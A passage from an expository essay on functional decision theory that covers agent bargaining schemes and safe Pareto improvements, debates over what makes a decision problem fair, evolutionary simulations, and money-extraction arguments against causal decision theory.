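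The paper proves another folk theorem. With a suitable measure of difference, players can sustain any outcome, however unequal, that gives each of them at least her guaranteed minimum. The paper also proves a more encouraging result for symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. If the measure treats the players alike and meets some further conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on must give both players the same payoff. The prisoner's dilemma above meets the condition on payoffs, but Chicken doesn't, because the effect of daring on the payoffs depends on whether the other driver dares.

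Neural networks were also trained on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation scored −1 and full defection −5. In 28 runs, each network first learned to do well against copies of itself and random opponents, and then the networks trained against each other. In 26 of these runs, the networks ended up partly cooperating, and the average score over all 28 was about −2.77. In another 26 runs without the first stage, the networks generally ended up defecting. The networks could therefore learn to cooperate in this game, but they generally needed the first stage to do so, and they cooperated less as they adapted to each other.

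### Lowering demands step by step

Kosoy proposes a way for agents to bargain without settling on a measure of similarity. Her "infra-Bayesian hagglers" are learning agents that start by trying for their best possible payoff and gradually lower their demands. When a group can guarantee its members' demands, it fixes its strategy, and the remaining agents keep lowering theirs.

For example, suppose Ann and Beth are dividing $100 and each starts by demanding all of it. If both lower their demands by $1 a minute, they agree on $50 each after 50 minutes. If Beth lowers hers by $2 a minute instead, they agree after about 33 minutes, and Ann gets $66.67 because she conceded more slowly. If neither will lower her demand far enough, they may never agree.

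In Kosoy's account, two sufficiently similar hagglers cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and every haggler gets at least the payoff she could have guaranteed herself. Kosoy expects three identical hagglers all to cooperate in a version of Dai's mixed population. If one of them lowers her demands much more slowly than the other two, she may defect while they cooperate. Kosoy suggests that Dai's CDT agent could become such a slow haggler without losing anything. If all three lower their demands at very different speeds, they may all defect.

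Under this proposal, agents compete through their choice of how fast to bargain. Kosoy compares that choice to Chicken, where slow bargainers are like drivers who go straight. An agent's speed depends partly on its prior, and she argues that no prior is best in every world. Dai says he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior were arbitrary. The proposal was also unfinished, and Kosoy withdrew some of her earlier claims while explaining it to Dai. She acknowledged that with more than two players, even identical hagglers can reach an outcome when another possible outcome would be better for everyone.

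### Safe Pareto improvements

If agents can't agree on how to divide a gain, they might still agree to make disagreement less harmful. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Each would get the same expected share of territory as from war, without the harm of fighting.

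This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off no matter how the parties would otherwise have played. The idea developed from unpublished work Caspar Oesterheld did in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the idea to programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default choice. If the defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out instead. In the Scheduling Game, two programs heading for different slots could both switch to slot 3 and earn $1 each. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, if players believe nobody will punish willingness to renegotiate, and under some further assumptions,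 each player can secure at least the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome. In Chicken, this minimum is $1 each, compared with a loss of $9 in a crash.

The floor could also change how people drive. If every crash instead paid each driver $1, daring would never earn less than swerving. Two drivers who would otherwise have swerved and earned $3 each might both dare and get $1 each.

Token games are designed to avoid this problem. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies games in which players first commit to a real action for each combination of announcements, then make their announcements, which have no other effect. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. In its example, Ann and Beth play the same game of Chicken, except that Beth can also concede,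 which gives Ann $8 and Beth nothing. Beth would normally never concede, because swerving always earns her more.

They agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead of driving. Their agreement turns each payoff of v dollars into 0.5v + 2.5 dollars:

| What they write | Payoffs in Chicken (Ann, Beth) | Payoffs under the agreement (Ann, Beth) |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −$9, −$9 | −$2, −$2 |
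| Only Ann writes "dare" | $5, $1 | $5, $3 |
| Only Beth writes "dare" | $1, $5 | $3, $5 |
| Both write "swerve" | $3, $3 | $4, $4 |

If only Ann writes "dare", for example, Beth concedes and Ann pays her $3 out of the $8. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, so each loses $2 on average.

Each player's payoffs change by the same formula in every outcome, so her incentives to dare or swerve stay the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players will therefore make the same choices. Neither has to reveal or justify her expectations about the original game. This matters if each expects to dare while the other swerves, because neither would then accept an even chance of each role, which is worth only $3.

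Without the option to concede, every outcome of this game except a crash already pays a total of $6, so payments between the drivers can't improve it. They could still sell an outsider a ticket that pays $24 if both write "dare". If both did, they would avoid the crash, collect $6 between them and pay the ticket holder, so each would still lose $9. If the outsider expects each driver to write "dare" one time in six, the ticket is worth about 67 cents to him. The drivers keep this money whatever they write. The scheme works only if selling the ticket doesn't affect what they write.

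A game may have many safe improvements, and players still have to agree on one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size. Token games with payments substantially increased how often an improvement existed and how much the players gained. But payments also tended to make it harder to choose between improvements, because they can shift gains from one player to the other.

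Agents might also fail to adopt any improvement. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AI systems, or people involved in their decisions, might lock in commitments that rule one out. For example, a driver in a game of Chicken who has already thrown out her steering wheel can't agree to settle the game on paper.

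## How could anyone tell whether the theory performs well?

In Dai's mixed population, the CDT agent does better than both FDT agents, and an FDT agent who takes the bomb dies to save $100. FDT's defenders don't count such results as defeats. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that, as far as they know, FDT never "systematically achieves lower utility" than a rival theory in a fair problem.

This claim is based on a search for counterexamples that found none, not on a proof. "Systematically" allows individual FDT agents to do badly, as when a blackmailer wrongly expects payment from someone who refuses to pay. "Fair" restricts the claim to problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Outside such problems, they say, no theory can beat all the others, since a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT. In the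 abstract of their journal paper, Soares and Levinstein claim more specifically that FDT agents outperform the others in settings such as those with accurate predictors.

### What makes a problem fair?

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares show why fairness is hard to define. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent, asks each player to press a left or right button, and fines players $1,000 if they press the same button as the copy. An FDT agent always matches her copy and pays the fine, while a CDT agent may press the other button and pay nothing. This seems unfair to the FDT agent, but it isn't easy to say why.

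Under one candidate definition, a problem is fair if everyone who does the same thing in it gets the same payoff. The button game meets this definition, because if the copy presses left, players lose $1,000 for pressing left and nothing for pressing right, and the organiser never checks which theory they follow. FDT therefore systematically loses a fair game under this definition, and the claim is false.

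Every other theory would fail by the same definition. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) describes a choice between a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, which is empty if a certain theory, say FDT, permits taking it and otherwise contains $2,000. If FDT permitted taking the opaque box, that box would be empty, so FDT prescribes the transparent box and its followers get $1,000. The opaque box therefore contains $2,000, and a CDT agent who works this out will take it. One can construct a similar problem for CDT or any other theory.

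Joyce defends causal decision theorists' poor results in Newcomb's problem by arguing that one-boxers get rich because the predictor gave them better options, not because they chose well. Skalse points out that this defense doesn't apply here, because all the players have the same boxes in front of them.

He also considers a stricter definition, on which two agents face the same problem only if they assign the same probability to every proposition. In the button game, an FDT agent who knows which theory she follows is certain that she will match the copy, and a CDT agent isn't. They therefore face different problems, and we can't count the FDT agent's worse result against FDT. But this definition also rules out comparisons between agents who know their own theories in Newcomb's problem, which is FDT's best-known success. A one-boxer can infer that box B is probably full, and a two-boxer that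 it is probably empty, so they also assign different probabilities.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest translating the game instead, and comparing how well an FDT agent does at acting differently from an FDT agent with how well a CDT agent does at acting differently from a CDT agent. Nobody who chooses predictably can win her own version, so the theories tie. In Skalse's problem, no agent can get more than $1,000 in the version for her own theory, and FDT agents get that much.

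Translation can also reverse a result. In an example that Schwarz worked out with a commenter, Alice pays Fred for walking her dog. She would normally pay him $10, but she has just read about FDT and realizes that if she paid him $20 and later asked for $9 back, FDT would prescribe returning it. This amuses her so much that she pays him $20 and later asks for the $9. If FDT's output were "keep it", she would have paid only $10, so FDT prescribes returning the $9. Fred ends up with $11 if he follows FDT, but keeps the $20 if he follows CDT.

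Alice never asked which theory Fred follows, so the commenter considers her fair by any normal definition. But if she had consulted whichever theory he follows, a CDT agent would have received $10, while an FDT agent would still have ended up with $11. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably use this version for the comparison, but they acknowledge that they have no principled, general way to translate problems. For example, if a predictor learned by studying 1,000 FDT agents, it is unclear whether the predictor in the version for CDT agents should have studied 1,000 CDT agents.

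Schwarz doubts that any definition of a fair problem will be neutral, because the theories disagree about what an outcome "depends on". If we mean evidential dependence, EDT will often do best. If we mean what would happen if the agent acted differently, causal decision theorists will call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in box B. He grants that on one reading FDT agents earn more in the long run in many fair problems, though not all, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

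### Newcomb's Revenge

The phrase "the problem at hand" also causes trouble. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes a demon who finds out what people would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, then puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for two-boxers and leaves it empty for one-boxers. Everyone who meets this demon takes both boxes, so people who would one-box in the ordinary problem get $1,000 and those who would two-box get $1,001,000. Schwarz calls this Newcomb's Revenge and thinks it is no less fair than the original, since each demon rewards a disposition.

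Yudkowsky and Soares had already excluded problems that punish an agent for what she would do in a different problem. The distinction is real, because an agent can get the million in Newcomb's problem by being someone who takes one box there, whereas nothing she would do in Newcomb's Revenge affects what is in the opaque box.

This reply assumes that we know what counts as a single problem. In counterfactual mugging, whether the predictor pays the agent on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. If heads and tails are separate problems, the mugging is as unfair as Newcomb's Revenge. If they are branches of one problem, we could also treat Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge as branches of one problem.

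Suppose that an agent will face one of them, that the probability of Revenge is q, and that both demons predict perfectly. She chooses what to do in Newcomb's problem using a prior that leaves open which she will face:

One-boxing: (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + q × $1,000

Two-boxing: (1 − q) × $1,000 + q × $1,001,000

One-boxing is better only if q is below a threshold slightly under one half, so an FDT agent who expected Revenge to be the more common problem would take both boxes in both problems. FDT agents therefore lose to the vengeful demon only when their prior assigns her a lower probability than the ordinary one. A commenter argues that she is much less likely, because people often reward those they judge trustworthy and rarely do the opposite. That seems right, but it is the kind of fact about the world that Schwarz said we need in order to say which disposition does better.

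### Which payoffs to count

Even people who agreed on a list of fair problems could disagree about how to score them. The version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a 99% accurate predictor shows how much this matters:

| What we compare | CDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if box B is full | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Payoff if box B is empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average over the situations each agent's dispositions bring about | $11,000 | $990,010 |
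| The same average, if an inspector also fines FDT agents $1,000,000 | $11,000 | −$9,990 |

The CDT agent never does worse if we hold the situation fixed, but the FDT agent does far better if we account for how an agent's dispositions affect which situation she faces. The last row is for a designer who must choose a program for a particular environment. She would build an FDT agent if the inspector were absent and a CDT agent if he were present.

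Schwarz uses all these comparisons against the claim that FDT agents "win". He agrees that a designer should consider how an agent's dispositions affect the choices it will face, but points out that in some environments she would be wise not to choose FDT. He also doubts that average success across a population is the right test of a decision theory. He thinks it is somewhat better to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, however they arise. On that test, he says, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

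Yudkowsky and Soares prefer what they call utility achieved, the average utility an agent would get by facing a problem repeatedly. They anticipate the complaint that Newcomb's problem simply rewards irrational people. One could defend any rule that way, they say. For example, "alphabetical decision theory" picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make people who follow this rule rich by rewarding only them, but that would be no reason to adopt it.

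One reply is that alphabetical decision theory does badly in almost every other problem, and that Newcomb's predictor responds to what an agent will do, while the inspector responds to how she decides. Agents can control what their decision procedure outputs but not which procedure they run. On this view, the inspector's fines are no evidence about which theory is better for making decisions.

This is a good reply to the inspector, but it doesn't help with the first row of the table. Once the agent can see what is in the boxes, the act with the best effects always pays most, so a measure that holds the contents fixed is bound to favour CDT. A measure that averages over the contents is bound to favour agents who influence the predictor well, so choosing between the two measures nearly settles the choice between the theories.

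One of Schwarz's commenters proposes a mechanical test, in which each theory is a program that takes in a problem and returns a strategy, and each problem is a program that takes in a strategy and returns a score. A theory passes if no other strategy scores higher than the one it returns, and the commenter claims that FDT always passes. But Skalse's problem seems to be a counterexample if the scoring program can run FDT to decide whether to fill the opaque box. FDT returns "transparent", which scores $1,000, while "opaque" would score $2,000. Schwarz replies to the commenter that FDT is still a sketch, and that somebody has to decide what counts as passing.

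*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) scores policies in this way, though the agents it tests don't follow FDT. They play Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one, against a predictor who reads their policy. One-boxing earns more on average whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%. A defender of CDT can accept that a one-boxing policy earns more when a predictor reads policies, and still deny that this makes one-boxing the rational choice once the boxes are in place.

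### Letting the theories compete

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, hoped to settle the issue empirically with a simulation in which agents play a game many times. In each generation, the program copies 1% of the agents, favouring high earners, and removes 1%, favouring low earners. It also gives a random new type to 0.1% of the agents.

Topper's first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 points each, and two defectors get 4 each. If only one player defects, she gets 10 and the other gets 1. The population of 10,000 is split equally among agents who always cooperate, agents who always defect (as CDT prescribes) and agents who follow FDT. Each player gets a signal of her opponent's type that is correct 90% of the time. Topper codes the FDT agents to assume that any two of them who get the same signal will make the same choice. They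 then calculate that they should cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent and defect otherwise.

In the first generation, FDT agents averaged 6.8 points, CDT agents 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. FDT agents went on to dominate the population. They also did so with six sets of random payoffs, and when CDT agents started with a large majority, though in that case FDT agents needed the random changes of type to start spreading. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. When it was right about 65% of the time, FDT agents eventually won.

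Much of this result comes from the set-up. FDT agents gain an advantage by recognizing one another and cooperating. Any type of agent programmed to cooperate only with its own kind would have the same advantage without reasoning about functions. The population also contains no impostors, meaning agents that give off the FDT signal and then defect. Among FDT agents, an impostor would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 points, while FDT agents average 6.7 against each other, so impostors would spread, at least until FDT agents had reason to distrust the signal.

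The coded agents also fall short of FDT. Topper acknowledges that they still defect after a misleading signal even when everyone in the population follows FDT and therefore knows her opponent's type. Agents who ignored the signal in such a population would all cooperate and get 7 points each. He left EDT out of the competition because of its problems and unpopularity, so his results can't show whether FDT does better than EDT.

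His second game is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, with rewards of 1,000 and 10,000 and a 99% accurate predictor. FDT agents average 9,910 points and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT quickly takes over, even if the population starts with no FDT agents. When Topper chose the rewards and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs. The simulation confirms that one-boxers leave more copies if the number of copies depends on average earnings. But both sides already agreed that one-boxers tend to be richer, and Schwarz objects to using those averages as the test.

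In the third game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to get as close as possible to two thirds of the average guess. A third of the players guess at random, a third follow CDT and a third follow FDT. In the first round, the CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two thirds of the average. From two different starting populations, the simulation settles at about 78% FDT agents and 22% CDT agents.

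The FDT agents do better here because Topper coded the CDT agents to ignore each other when predicting the average. He calls this treatment "perhaps rather shallow". A CDT agent can expect other CDT agents to guess as it does without thinking that its guess affects theirs. If the CDT agents took each other into account, both types would correctly guess 20 and neither would have an advantage.

### Would an agent pay to lose?

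Another test is whether an agent voluntarily loses money, meaning that it loses some when it could have walked away and lost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) use this test in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, instead of asking which agents end up richest. They accept that every theory does worse than some rival in a problem that rewards the rival's followers. But that alone doesn't give anyone a general way to take money from an agent. By contrast, if a theory leads its followers to lose money voluntarily, other people have an incentive to put them in situations where they will.

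In their main example, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3, and he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average.

A CDT agent buys one anyway. The seller can't have predicted that he would buy both, so at least one box contains $3. Whatever he thinks she predicted, he must think at least one box has a probability of 0.5 or more of containing $3. His choice can't affect what is in that box, so he values buying it at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

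Oesterheld and Conitzer then add a step that makes the loss certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The CDT agent knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

One defence of CDT is that the buyer might be unpredictable. But the seller only has to predict his choice better than chance if she adjusts the amount in the boxes, and most people are at least that predictable in games like rock-paper-scissors. The buyer could toss a coin to decide, but a CDT agent never strictly prefers to do so, and the seller could empty the boxes if she saw him tossing one.

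An FDT agent passes this test if her graph has an arrow from her function to the prediction. She values buying either box at −$0.25, so she buys neither and has no reason to pay on Monday. The arrow would be missing if, for example, the seller relied on a trait that influences purchases the way the lesion influences smoking. She would then reason like the CDT agent, treating the contents of the boxes as independent of her output, and buy a box. If the seller's predictions were still 75% accurate for FDT agents, those agents would lose as much as CDT agents do, whereas EDT agents would still refuse to buy.

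Counterfactual mugging is a harder case for FDT. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent hands over $100 that she could have kept, which looks like a voluntary loss. Before the toss, however, her policy had an expected value of $4,950, and an honest mugger who makes this offer to many FDT agents will lose money on average. Whether she fails the test depends on whether we count her gains and losses from before the toss or after it, and people already disagreed about that. The CDT agent in the box sale, by contrast, loses on average whether we count from before the prediction or after it.

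FDT offers some protection against being drained of money. Suppose that refusing every offer costs nothing, whatever anyone predicted. An agent who chooses policies can always refuse everything, which is worth $0, so the policy she picks must have an expected value of at least $0 under her prior. If her prior and her graph are accurate, no seller can expect to profit from her. This argument doesn't cover blackmail, where refusing can leave her worse off, or a swindler who convinces her that a prediction depended on her decision function when it didn't.

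### Joyce's representation theorem

Decision theorists also use representation theorems to defend their theories without comparing winnings. According to such a theorem, anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. One typical condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Joyce proved a theorem of this kind in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), and Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT "borrows" it.

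Schwarz reports that the draft he refereed claimed Joyce's theorem could carry over straightforwardly to functional decision theory, and he doubts this. The theorem requires the agent's probabilities to remain coherent under a supposition, and Schwarz had already questioned whether they do when the supposition is impossible. It also requires an act to be true on the supposition used to evaluate it. In the blackmail case, if the agent's function outputs "refuse", the letter rarely comes, so she rarely has anything to refuse. With the error rate of 0.09%, the probability that she refuses is 0.0009, but the theorem requires it to be 1.

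A defender could repair this by applying the theorem to outputs instead of acts. The proposition "My function outputs 'refuse' on seeing the letter" is certain if we suppose it true, whether or not a letter arrives. Kocurek's approach to impossible suppositions, or a dependence graph, might keep the probabilities coherent. But the theorem would then be about an agent's preferences between outputs of her function, and the defender would have to explain why those preferences should meet Joyce's conditions. Schwarz also asks which of CDT's conditions on preference FDT rejects.

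He considers a representation theorem optional, and says he wouldn't much mind its absence if Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't claimed to have one. Such a theorem also wouldn't show that FDT is better than its rivals, since EDT has one too.
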